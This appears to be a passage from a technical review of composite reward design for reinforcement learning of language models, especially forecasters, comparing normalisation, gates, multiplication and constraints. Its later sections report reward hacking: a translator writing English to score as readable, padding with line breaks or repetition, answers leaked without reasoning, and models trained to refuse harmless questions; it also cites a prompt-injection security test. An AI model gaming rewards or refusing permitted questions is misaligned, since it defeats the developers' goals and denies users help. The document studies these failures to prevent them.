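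Results from other groups vary a lot. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, trained a model to describe images, with continuous scores for correctness, coverage and writing quality. On a test of correctness and completeness, training with separately normalised scores raised the model's result from 43.3 to 52.0, while training with GRPO on the sum lowered it to 38.0. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, applied a version without the batch step to a format score and an accuracy score, and gained only 0.4 to 2.1 points over GRPO. Separate normalisation may help most when the raw scores are badly out of balance, which a pilot run would show.

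### When one missing value costs as much as 48

Dividing by the group's standard deviation hides how large the original differences were. Suppose seven of eight forecasts contain all 96 values and one contains 95. The incomplete forecast gets −2.65 on completeness and the others get 0.38 each. If the incomplete forecast had only 48 values, it would still get −2.65.

Now suppose the accuracy scores run from 0.80 to 0.87 in steps of 0.01, and the best forecast is the one with the missing value. It gets 1.53 for accuracy and −2.65 for completeness, so its sum with equal weights is −1.12. The worst forecast gets −1.53 for accuracy and 0.38 for completeness, a sum of −1.15. The update therefore discourages the best forecast almost as strongly as the worst. With a plain sum and Time-R1's 0.1 for completeness, the missing value would have lowered the best forecast's total by only 0.001, and it would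 still have scored highest.

Normalising over the batch doesn't help, because it changes every advantage in the batch in the same way. A low weight on completeness helps only partly. At 0.1, the best forecast ranks first again, but a forecast missing half its values loses just as little. Since GRPO tends to make nearly all forecasts complete, groups like this one should become more common as training goes on.

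A fixed scale keeps the penalty in proportion to the number of missing values. If completeness had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the pilot run, the penalty would be 0.1 for one missing value and 5 for 48. A developer who prefers to normalise in every group can add a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. With 0.05 added, the forecast missing one value gets −0.17 and the one missing half its values gets −2.03. Programs often already add a constant to avoid dividing by zero, but it is too small to have an effect here.

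GDPO has a further problem with event forecasts. It divides the Brier component by its standard deviation within the group, the same division that pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1 in the first section. A developer can leave that component undivided, or give it a fixed scale, and normalise only the others.

### Changing the denominator instead

CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method from the previous section, avoids the problem with the missing value differently. It keeps the ordinary total, so a small loss stays small. Its denominator is the square root of the sum of all the correlations between components, counting each component's correlation with itself as 1.

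The missing value still affects how much the group counts. In the example above, the denominator would be 0.92 if the best forecast lacked the value and 1.78 if the worst one did, so the first group would count almost twice as much as the second, although both contain the same small fault.

The method did well in code generation. The table gives the share of programming problems solved, averaged over four test sets.

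| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO had no clear advantage over GRPO here except on the largest model. CorrGRPO's lead may have little to do with correlations. The largest model solved 50.7% when Hu and colleagues trained it with DAPO and 50.3% with CISPO, both general variants of GRPO. Changes unrelated to multiple rewards were therefore enough to get most of CorrGRPO's improvement over GRPO. Using CorrGRPO's denominator in GDPO's batch step slightly lowered the result, from 48.9% to 48.2%.

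In tool calling, CorrGRPO raised the share of fully correct calls by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points on test examples like those in training. The percentages fit a test of about 70 examples, so the gains are one to three more correct calls per model. CorrGRPO's average gains on a separate benchmark were 1.1 to 4.0 points.

The security test is closer to the conflict between accuracy and visible peaks. An agent had to finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. It could avoid most attacks by doing very little, so the rewards for usefulness and security can conflict. On a benchmark not used in training, attacks succeeded 5.5 to 8.0% of the time after CorrGRPO and 8.8 to 13.9% after GRPO. On new tasks of the kind used in training, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60% to 90% for the smallest model but hardly changed for the other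 two.

CorrGRPO may also reduce the push towards extreme probabilities in event forecasts. If only the Brier score varies within a group, the denominator is 1, so the method only subtracts the mean from the reward and avoids the push. A second component can bring some of the bias back. For example, if the Brier score has a correlation of 0.5 with an explanation score when the event happens and −0.5 when it doesn't, the denominators are 1.73 and 1, which is still a much smaller distortion than the almost eightfold one in the first section.

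Since CorrGRPO leaves the balance between components as it was, a developer would still need a pilot run to set the weights.

### Gates and multiplication

Adding scores lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another, which is how a row of 96 zeros beat three poor forecasts in the first section. Multiplying them prevents this. If the reward is accuracy times the share of values present, the row of zeros earns nothing, however complete it is. Answers A to D above would earn 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so the rough but complete forecast beats the close but half-finished one without any change to the weights. Cast-R1 uses completeness this way.

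But the other three answers in that group had no accuracy either, so multiplying the rewards gives all four a 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Adding the rewards trained the model to do the wrong thing here, but it can also reward an inaccurate model for writing more of the series, which multiplication can't do until some answer has a little accuracy.

Multiplying also goes wrong when rewards are negative. If the reward is a negated Brier score of −0.25, multiplying it by 0.5 to penalize poor formatting raises it to −0.125. The developer has to make the scores positive first, for example by using 1 minus the Brier score.

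A gate is a stricter version, in which a component counts only if the answer meets a condition. Liu and colleagues fixed the mathematics reward with a gate that gave credit for short answers only if they were correct. They had first tried lowering the weight on length, but cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit.

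Under GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model got 57.7% of the AIME problems right with the gate and 53.1% without it, compared with 55.4% before training. But the gate raised the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, the gate also raised AIME accuracy, to 53.3%, but slightly lowered accuracy on three of the other four test sets. Changing the weight on length had a steadier effect with the gate.

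In forecasting, a developer could reward peaks only when the normalised error is below 1, meaning that the forecast beats a flat line. This would stop a model from getting peak rewards with wild guesses. It wouldn't stop the nearly flat forecast with a tiny bump, described in the section on checking the sum, because that forecast has a low error.

A gate that depends on accuracy can distort the probabilities a model reports. Suppose a good explanation earns a bonus of 0.1, but only when the Brier score is 0.04 or less, which requires a probability of at least 80% on the actual outcome. A model that believes an outcome is 70% likely never earns the bonus by reporting 70%. Reporting 80% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.07 to its expected bonus, so training rewards exaggeration. A gate that only requires a readable format doesn't have this effect, because the model can pass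 it with any probability.

The choice of limits also matters. Ye and colleagues counted the writing score only if a description was between half and twice as long as a reference description. When they removed the lower limit and raised the upper one to three times the reference length, the model wrote descriptions about 40% shorter than before training. Shorter descriptions contain fewer mistakes, but the model's score for correctness and completeness fell from 43.3 to 39.4.

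Ye and colleagues also compared the gate with a penalty that grew steadily as the length moved outside an accepted range. The correctness and completeness scores were almost equal, at 52.0 with the gate and 52.7 with the penalty. The gate did better on a test of how well another model could answer questions from the description alone, scoring 75.3 against 72.7. They think the steady penalty pulls the model towards the reference length too early, before it has tried much else.

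### When most answers fail the gate

Kim and colleagues give any music program that doesn't run a negative score on both components. Before training, only 19% of the 8-billion-parameter model's programs ran. At that rate, about 18% of groups of eight would have no working program and another 35% would have exactly one. More than half the groups would therefore have no two working programs to compare, so the model couldn't learn from them what makes one working program better than another.

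Reinforcement learning from that starting point stalled. The model learned to write short lists of notes, which ran but captured very little of the music. When most answers fail, a model can learn mainly the easiest way to pass the gate. A forecasting model might similarly learn to output a correctly tagged row of identical temperatures.

The remedy was to fine-tune the model first on about 10,000 examples of music paired with programs. After that, 62% of its programs ran. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would have at most one working answer. Reinforcement learning then raised the share that ran to 99%, and a score for matching the notes rose from 0.46 to 0.73. On music from a different source, the same score rose from 0.10 to 0.60, so most of the improvement there came after the model could pass the gate fairly often. Time-R1's initial fine-tuning on tagged forecasts probably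 helped in the same way.

If examples are hard to get, a developer can give partial credit instead, adding a completeness reward to the other rewards at first and multiplying by it once most forecasts have all their values.

### Weights that change during training

That switch is a simple case of training in stages. A program can also adjust the weights continuously, and the Quark work on medical answers compares two ways of doing this.

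The simpler scheme is meant to give every component an equal share of the total reward. A component's share is its weight times its average reward, divided by the total. If the share is too large, the program lowers the weight. In training, the weights and rewards swung up and down. Xu and colleagues explain that the model learned formatting quickly, so the program cut its weight and raised the weights on medical reasoning, which the model couldn't yet do well. Formatting then got worse, its weight went back up, and the cycle repeated. Between steps 200 and 400 of 700, the model largely stopped calling for images where it should have.

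The scheme also balances each reward's share of the total, which is the wrong quantity. A format score that is always 1 would have a large share but no influence on the update. Balancing the effective weights would make more sense.

Their preferred scheme multiplies a base weight by three factors:

- A difficulty factor raises the weight when the component's average score is below a target.
- A pessimism factor raises it when the model does poorly enough that serious errors are likely.
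- A redundancy factor lowers it when the component correlates with others.

Senior doctors compared the two schemes on 100 hard questions. They preferred the three-factor answers 32 times and the equal-share answers 15 times, with 53 ties. They found 9 severe errors in the three-factor answers and 21 in the equal-share ones. This is good evidence against equal shares, but it doesn't show that changing weights beat well-chosen fixed ones, because the comparison included no run with fixed weights. The closest was a run without the difficulty factor, in which the weights stayed low and almost flat and the honesty score fell steadily.

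A forecaster would have to adapt the redundancy factor, which is 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the component's correlations with the others, ignoring their signs). If accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with both peaks and troughs, which are uncorrelated with each other, the factor is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.67 for the other two. Accuracy loses the most weight because it overlaps with both of the others. Because the factor ignores signs, two components that conflict also lose weight as if they were duplicates.

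The difficulty factor needs targets the model can reach. On noisy series, no forecaster can locate every peak, so a target of 90% would keep the weight on peaks high for the whole run.

Hu and colleagues summarise a method from Lu and colleagues (2025) that searches for a good trade-off more directly by adjusting the weights. One version adjusts them to widen the range of trade-offs the model achieves, and another adjusts them according to each component's gradient, which is the direction in which that component pushes the model.

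However the weights change during training, the final ones most affect how the trained model forecasts. A developer could reward peaks early, to move the model away from flat forecasts, and then reward only accuracy. But if peaks and accuracy conflict, the last stage may flatten the forecasts again.

### Thresholds in place of weights

Often a secondary component only has to be good enough. An operator may want the most accurate forecast possible from a model that delivers at least 99% of the values on average. The developer can write that down as a constraint and let the program find the weight, usually called λ:

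reward = accuracy + λ × completeness

new λ = old λ + step size × (0.99 − average completeness), but never below 0

If average completeness is 0.95 and the step size is 0.5, λ rises by 0.02 at each update. Once completeness passes 0.99, λ falls again. When λ is zero, extra completeness adds nothing to the reward, so training optimizes only accuracy.

Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2023, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They found that each part of a composite reward tracked quality only up to a threshold, which depended on how the parts were correlated. Their multipliers kept training from pushing a part beyond its useful range. Also in 2023, Dai and colleagues used constraints in Safe RLHF to make a chatbot as helpful as possible within limits on harm.

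In forecasting, λ would also indicate how much accuracy the model gives up to meet a requirement. In the earlier example of an oil-temperature peak at an uncertain hour, the flat plateau had an expected MSE of 3.43 and the best forecast with a clearly visible peak had 4.29. Suppose the accuracy reward is the negative MSE and the developer requires a visible peak in 80% of such forecasts. The peak gets a higher total reward than the plateau only when λ is above 0.86, the difference between the two MSEs. The program would move λ towards 0.86, and λ would probably swing around that value as the model switches between the two forecasts. The developer could then decide whether visible peaks are worth that much extra error.

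If no model can meet the requirement, λ keeps growing until accuracy hardly matters, so λ needs an upper limit. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives λ × completeness a different influence in every group. Subtracting the group mean without dividing avoids this.

A constraint on an average can be met even when some individual answers fail. If software crashes whenever a forecast has 95 values instead of 96, a gate on each answer is the better choice.

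### Matching the option to the task

| Situation | Option to try first |
|---|---|
| A few components whose spreads change slowly | Fixed weights from a pilot run |
| Components on very different scales, all with meaningful differences | Normalise each component in every group |
| A component that nearly every answer satisfies | A fixed scale, or a constant added to its standard deviation |
| Probabilities of events | Reward minus mean for the Brier score, with fixed weights on the rest |
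| Sensible weights, but components that agree on some prompts and conflict on others | CorrGRPO's denominator |
| Answers that are useless unless they meet a condition, which most already do | A gate or multiplication |
| The same condition, but most answers fail it | Fine-tuning or partial credit first, then the gate |
| A hard component that stops improving once the model has learned the easy ones | A higher weight on it for one stage of training |
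| A secondary quality that has to be good enough on average | A constraint |

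## Composite rewards that models have gamed

If one component of a reward is easier to raise than the others, a model may increase its total reward by raising that component in a way that makes its answers useless. Researchers ran into this long before they trained language models. The simulated bicycle rider mentioned earlier, which rode in circles to collect its bonus, came from a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to stack one brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the hand flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested deliberately flawed rewards, some of which had the right goals but the wrong weights. More capable programs often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse on the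 real goals.

### A readable translation in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. The reward added two scores, BLEURT and jReadability, with equal nominal weights. BLEURT estimates how well a translation matches a reference translation, and jReadability rates how easy a Japanese text is to read.

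One of the models, Llama, stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives and let many people work from home, it answered with a simpler sentence in English. This scored high on readability because an English sentence contains no difficult Japanese words. It received 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56, while a Japanese translation from another run received 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. GRPO trained the model to increase this total, which favored answers like the English one. Readability also varied more within groups than accuracy did, which gave it a larger effective weight.

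The table shows the results for all three models. The last column gives a comparison by another language model, GPT-4o-mini, of each model's translations before and after training, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
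| | Each score normalised | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | Each score normalised | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| | Each score normalised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

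Llama's accuracy fell during training while its readability rose, which was the first sign of trouble. That pattern alone doesn't prove that a model is gaming the reward. Sarashina's accuracy also fell under GRPO, yet the judge preferred its translations to the original ones two times out of three. Llama's case was only shown to be different by the judge's assessment and a reading of the translations.

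Llama did the same when translating into Chinese, with a different readability score. A language detector classified 14.7% of its translations as something other than Chinese before training, 68.7% after GRPO, and 70.7% after GRPO without the division. When the researchers normalised each score separately, the share was 5.6%.

They also tried a simpler fix, giving a very bad readability score to any text the detector didn't recognise as Chinese. With this penalty, GRPO's share of non-Chinese translations fell to 1.2%, and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. Normalising each score as well raised the win rate only to 74.0%, so most of the damage came from one faulty score. Normalisation reduces that score's influence, but text in the wrong language is still scored as easy to read.

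A third fix, which also prevented the hack, was to estimate each score's mean and variance once, on older translation data, and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that using a sensible scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. They warn that training with fixed values can be unstable because the statistics differ between datasets.

Each fix has a drawback. With normalisation, the readability of Llama's Japanese barely rose during training, from 0.67 to 0.69. The language penalty works only if the developer already knows about the hack. Sampling more answers per prompt didn't help. As the group size rose from two to six, Sarashina's readability under GRPO increased from 0.77 to 0.87, but its accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

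### Line breaks that counted as reasoning

In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts. A response could earn one point each for the right format, a correct answer and a length of 150 to 400 tokens. It could earn more for naming the type of chart, rebuilding its data table, and reasoning in steps similar to those of a reference solution.

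Some models reached the required length with long runs of line breaks or by repeating the same step. The length reward for this padding was as large as the reward for a correct answer. The problem was most common in smaller models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning and suddenly had to write much more. Sinha and colleagues saw this kind of behavior mostly early in training, when it could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered.

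They made two changes to the length reward:

- A response of 100 tokens or more earns half a point, and one that passes 150 earns the full point.
- A response with more than five line breaks in a row earns nothing for length.

The first change lets a model lengthen its reasoning gradually. Previously, a response of 110 tokens earned nothing for length, so the length reward did not favor it over a response of 40 tokens. The second change blocks only one kind of filler, so a model that repeats the same sentence can still earn the length point, although it may lose some reward for straying from the reference steps.

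Sinha and colleagues don't report the drawbacks of the changes or compare training with and without them. On ChartFC, a set of yes-or-no questions about charts, the model got 69.2% right before training, 58.6% after training on only the basic rewards for accuracy, format and length, and 77.6% after training on all the components. These results don't show whether filler caused the drop to 58.6%.

### Repetition on hard mathematics problems

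In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first rewarded two models only for correct answers to mathematics problems. The models' reasoning grew until it no longer fitted in the space available, and accuracy then fell. To control the length, the researchers added a reward term that favoured short reasoning when the answer was right and longer reasoning when it was wrong.

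The table gives the reward at different lengths, calculated from their settings. (The printed formula swaps the two ends of the scale, so the table follows their description.)

| Length, as a share of the limit | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | −10.00 | −10.00 |

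The reward was meant to make a model keep thinking when it was unsure of its answer. But a model that can't solve a problem gains about 7.1 points by stretching a wrong answer from 25% to 75% of the length limit, even if the extra text contains no reasoning. At that length, a correct answer earns only 2.6 points more than a wrong one.

With enough training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model began to repeat itself on hard questions, because the length term for wrong answers rewarded the repetition. Yeo and colleagues also counted how often the model wrote "alternatively," which they used as a sign that it was trying another approach. The count fell, so the model was exploring fewer ideas as its reasoning got longer.

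The fix was a penalty for repetition. A program looks for any sequence of 40 tokens that has already occurred in the response and gives each token in the repeated copy a reward of −0.05. The model then scored better on tests and wrote shorter reasoning. But the penalty has to be stronger when the model gets few answers right, because the length term then pushes harder towards long responses.

The repetition penalty also worked better when it applied mainly to the tokens around the repetition. In one comparison, limiting how far back the penalty reached raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 55.7% to 58.0%. Yeo and colleagues could do this because they used PPO, an older training method in which different tokens can receive different advantages. Standard GRPO gives the whole response one advantage, so a developer using it would have to subtract the penalty from the total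 reward, which would affect every token equally.

For a forecaster, the penalty would also have to apply only to the reasoning, not to the forecast itself. A river may stay at 2.1 metres for two days, and a correct hourly forecast would then repeat that number 48 times.

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that models exploited rewards for longer responses. When the researchers rewarded the number of reasoning actions in a solution, such as checking a step, they capped the count to limit the same problem.

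### Medical answers without the reasoning

A model can also skip work that no component rewards. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward for correct answers in a set format. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) reports that the model got around the instructions in two ways. Sometimes it stated the answer in the space meant for reasoning, without giving any reasons. At other times it wrote its reasoning before that space's opening tag. It earned the correctness reward in both cases, because that reward depended only on the final letter.

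Bin Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for each:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

A program computes the leak penalty by measuring how similar the reasoning is in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity passes a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity, which is at most 1. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

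A correct answer with no reasoning still earns at least 0.5, while a wrong answer with careful reasoning earns 0. That order may be right for an exam, but it means the penalties discourage shortcuts only when the model could also have found the answer by reasoning. The formula for correctness also covers every combination of answer and format except a right answer in the wrong format, which is one of the two cases the reward is supposed to handle.

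Two models of 3 billion parameters were trained on 1,000 exam questions and tested on 200 questions from the same source and 200 other health questions. The arrows show the change from training without the penalties to training with them.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Responses flagged as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam questions | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
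| Llama, exam questions | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama, other health questions | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen. Llama did slightly worse in both respects on the unfamiliar questions, though a drop from 20% to 15% on 200 questions is only ten answers.

A bigger problem is that the flags come from the same two checks that set the penalties. A model that learned to leak answers in words unlike the listed phrases would appear to have stopped leaking them. In a separate test of different thresholds, the share of flagged responses fell from 13% to 2%, but almost all of them were flagged for having too much text before the reasoning. Leaked answers made up at most 1% even without the penalties, so the leak penalty had little to correct in that test.

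The outside checks are inconclusive. Fifteen people compared responses from the penalised Llama with those from the original Llama, but the useful comparison would have been with a model trained without the penalties. They reportedly preferred the penalised model more than five times as often as the original, but such a preference among 150 comparisons would give a test statistic of at least 27, not the reported 13.36. Two language models also rated responses for signs of hacking, and their ratings had a correlation of zero.

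Another option is to check the reasoning itself. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, whose reward comes from a separate verifier that checks whether the reasoning is correct.

### Refusing harmless questions

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared several reward designs on one task. They gave models with 2 to 32 billion parameters an image and a question, and trained them to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The first reward depended mainly on whether the model refused.

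| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2.0 | 0.5 |

This reward was made lopsided on purpose, to see how models would respond. Suppose a model thinks a question has probability p of being dangerous and no chance of being ambiguous. Refusing has an expected reward of 4.5p − 1.5 and answering has one of 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing is better whenever p is above 1/3. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% were dangerous, so a model that couldn't tell dangerous questions from the rest would score higher by refusing everything. The reward also deducted 0.01 per word, which favoured a short refusal over a full answer.

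The models learned to refuse harmless questions, often with a stock phrase. Yao and colleagues noticed the damage by having a much larger model judge the responses. As the smallest model trained, its reward rose steadily while the judge's rating fell to about one point out of ten below its level before reinforcement learning.

The second reward reduced the points for refusing or answering and added a bonus of up to three points for using the words of a reference answer. The third also gave points for mentioning things visible in the image and deducted points for words found neither in the reference nor in a list of those things. The table shows the share of responses the judge classed as reward hacking in tests without ambiguous questions.

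| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference words | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With reference words and image contents | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The second reward helped at every size. The improvement probably came mostly from rewarding words shared with the reference answer, because the refusal part of the second reward still favours refusing when p is above about 36%, almost the same threshold as before. A stock refusal shares few words with a helpful answer, so it now loses most of the three points. This fix requires a reference answer for every training question.

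Adding the third reward worsened results again at every size. A model could earn this reward by naming objects in the picture without using them to answer the question. The differences are only two to three percentage points, but all are in the same direction.

Yao and colleagues blame the word matching, not the idea of rewarding attention to the image. They cite an experiment in which a large model judged whether responses about charts relied on the image, and the rate of hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the experiment also changed the task, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the better check.

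When the researchers added ambiguous questions to the training and test sets, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1% with the first reward, 30.6% with the second and 36.7% with the third.

Even the best combination made some answers worse. With the second reward, the largest model improved slightly on average, but the judge rated 26.4% of its responses lower than the ones it gave before reinforcement learning. With the first reward, that share was 54.9%.

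To find out whether training had caused the failures, Yao and colleagues looked at responses that earned a higher training reward than the original model's responses to the same questions. In several runs, hacking was more common among these than among all responses, which is good evidence that the reward favoured hacking. It doesn't fully show that training caused each failure, because the calculation doesn't account for whether the original response had the same fault.

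In a separate stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal sentence, +1 for anything else containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long responses. The hacking rate was 48 to 53% under GRPO and 67 to 68% under RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as GRPO's reward minus the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues think the division slows the hacking by shrinking extreme rewards. If so, a developer who drops it to get better probabilities also loses some protection against a badly chosen bonus. But the RLOO runs also handled the penalty for drifting from the reference model differently, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

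### When the model ignores a component

The score on one reward can also fall without the model gaming anything. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions with two rewards, one from a model that predicts which answers people will like and one for staying close to the length of a reference answer. The preference reward tends to favour long answers, so the two conflict. Under GRPO, Qwen's preference score rose from 5.55 to 5.81, and its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. The answers may simply have been longer and better liked, and these figures don't show that the model found a loophole in either score.

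Normalising the two rewards kept both close to their starting values, at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both goals matter equally. But a developer could get nearly the same scores without training the model, and so still has to choose between longer and better-liked answers.

Raising a component's effective weight may be enough when a model ignores it, but makes the problem worse when a model exploits it. In that case, the developer has to change what the score measures or limit the component's influence. A higher weight on readability would have rewarded the Llama translator even more for writing English.

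### Observed and suspected gaming in forecasting

Researchers have seen forecasting models game rewards that have only one or two components. Two examples are the model trained to predict which research ideas would succeed and OpenForecaster, with its "Unknown" answers.

The gibberish in the Polymarket work is closer to an oversight in the reward's design. No component rewarded bad writing, but none discouraged it until Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added their penalties.

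For numerical series, the main concern so far is that training may reinforce "safe" forecasts that copy recent values or draw a flat line at the mean. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning*, the published version of the Time-R1 paper, warns that this may happen because GRPO reinforces the best answer in a group even when all of them are mediocre.

The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often Time-R1 made such forecasts under ordinary GRPO. The paper's own version of GRPO learned faster and ended with a slightly higher reward. These results are consistent with the warning, but other effects of the method could explain them equally well.

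Of the two safe forecasts, the flat line would get nothing from the structural reward because it has no peaks or troughs, so it would depend on the accuracy and completeness terms. The copy of the last four days has all 96 values and a full set of peaks. If the oil temperature rises every afternoon and falls every night, those peaks will be at roughly the right hours, and the copy can do well on almost every component.

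Copying past values isn't always gaming, since forecasters often use the previous day's or week's values as a baseline, and that baseline can be hard to beat on a regular series. Copying becomes a problem when the past readings contain a sign of change, such as a steady rise in load, and the model copies them anyway because trying to predict the change would often score lower.

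## Testing a composite reward before, during and after training

Before training a forecasting model, a developer can test the reward by writing a few deliberately bad forecasts, scoring them with the reward program, and comparing their scores with that of an honest attempt. A similar test with a single sentence could have exposed the fault in the readability score that led a translation model to answer in English.

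### Scoring bad forecasts by hand

Tao and colleagues printed every weight in Cast-R1's reward, so it is possible to test the reward on paper. A flat line at the true mean has a normalised error of 1. Assume that this error splits equally between the trend and seasonal parts, and that the program finds no peaks or troughs in a flat line. The line then earns the constant, plus its weighted scores for overall error and for the two parts:

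0.10 + 0.70 × 0.591 + 0.20 × 0.712 = 0.66

The maximum is 1.20, so a forecast with no daily cycle at all gets more than half of it.

Adding a tiny wave to the line, a hundredth of a degree high with a peak every five steps, raises the reward by 0.20, to 0.86. Cast-R1 allows a timing error of two steps either way, so every hour is close enough to a forecast peak and a forecast trough to count as a match. The forecast therefore matches every true peak and trough, except perhaps at the very ends of the series. To gain 0.20 from the overall error term alone, a forecaster would have to cut the normalised error from 1 to about 0.15.

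The wave can be irregular. If the values on the line differ only by random jitter in the last decimals, with no ties, a true peak still has about a 99% chance of a match. It is missed only if seven neighbouring values have no peak among the middle five, which happens in just 64 of the 5,040 possible orderings. A language model that writes slightly uneven numbers could therefore get nearly all of the structural reward by accident.

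These figures come from the printed formula, not from Cast-R1's code or a training run, and they depend on how the program detects peaks. Tao and colleagues use a sliding window but don't give its size. The calculation counts any point higher than its two neighbours as a peak. If a peak had to be the highest value within nine steps on either side, the wave's peaks would have to be at least ten steps apart and would cover only about half the hours. A detector that accepts ties would count every point on a flat line as both a peak and a trough, so the line would earn 0.86 without any wave.

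A genuine forecast also earns 0.86 if it has a normalised error of 0.5, has as many peaks and troughs as the true series, and places half of them correctly. Training would therefore barely favour it over the flat line with a wave.

### Repairing the peak score

A developer could count false peaks, require a minimum height, or give credit for peaks only when the forecast is accurate enough. The next table shows how these fixes perform on a four-day hourly series with four true peaks and four true troughs. The tall wave rises by one standard deviation of the true series from trough to peak. The tiny bumps are four small rises and dips at the right hours on an otherwise flat line.

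| Repair | Tiny wave | Tall wave | Tiny bumps | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Count false peaks | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Minimum height of one standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Both of these | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Credit only if normalised error is below 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

To penalize false peaks, the program can divide twice the number of matches by the total number of true and forecast peaks. The wave matches all four true peaks but has about 19 peaks in 96 hours, so it gets 8 ÷ 23, or 0.35 of the credit. A model that has learned the daily cycle can still get credit for tiny bumps by putting exactly four of them at the usual hours.

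A minimum height stops the bumps but not the tall wave. The tall wave raises the normalised error only from 1 to about 1.14, which lowers its reward by about 0.02, while its structure adds 0.20. With both repairs, the tall wave keeps some of that gain but scores well below the honest attempt.

The accuracy gate does best in the table, but a forecast that follows the slow trend and leaves out the daily cycle could still pass it and get the full structural reward by adding a tiny wave. Using all three repairs is safer, provided the developer accepts the extra error that visible peaks can cause when their timing is uncertain.

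### Other forecasts to try

A developer can test the reward by scoring a copy of past data as a forecast. Suppose repeating the last 96 readings gives a normalised error of 0.5 and puts all the peaks at about the right hours. Cast-R1's formula gives this copy a reward of 0.96. A genuine forecast that matches half the peaks would need a normalised error of about 0.23 to get the same reward. The developer should run the test on ordinary weeks and on weeks when the pattern changed, since copying is a bad forecast only when the pattern changes.

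The test for too few values uses a forecast that is perfect for 48 hours and then stops. This forecast earns at most 0.60, less than the flat-line forecast. Cast-R1 passes the test because its completeness factor multiplies the rest of the reward.

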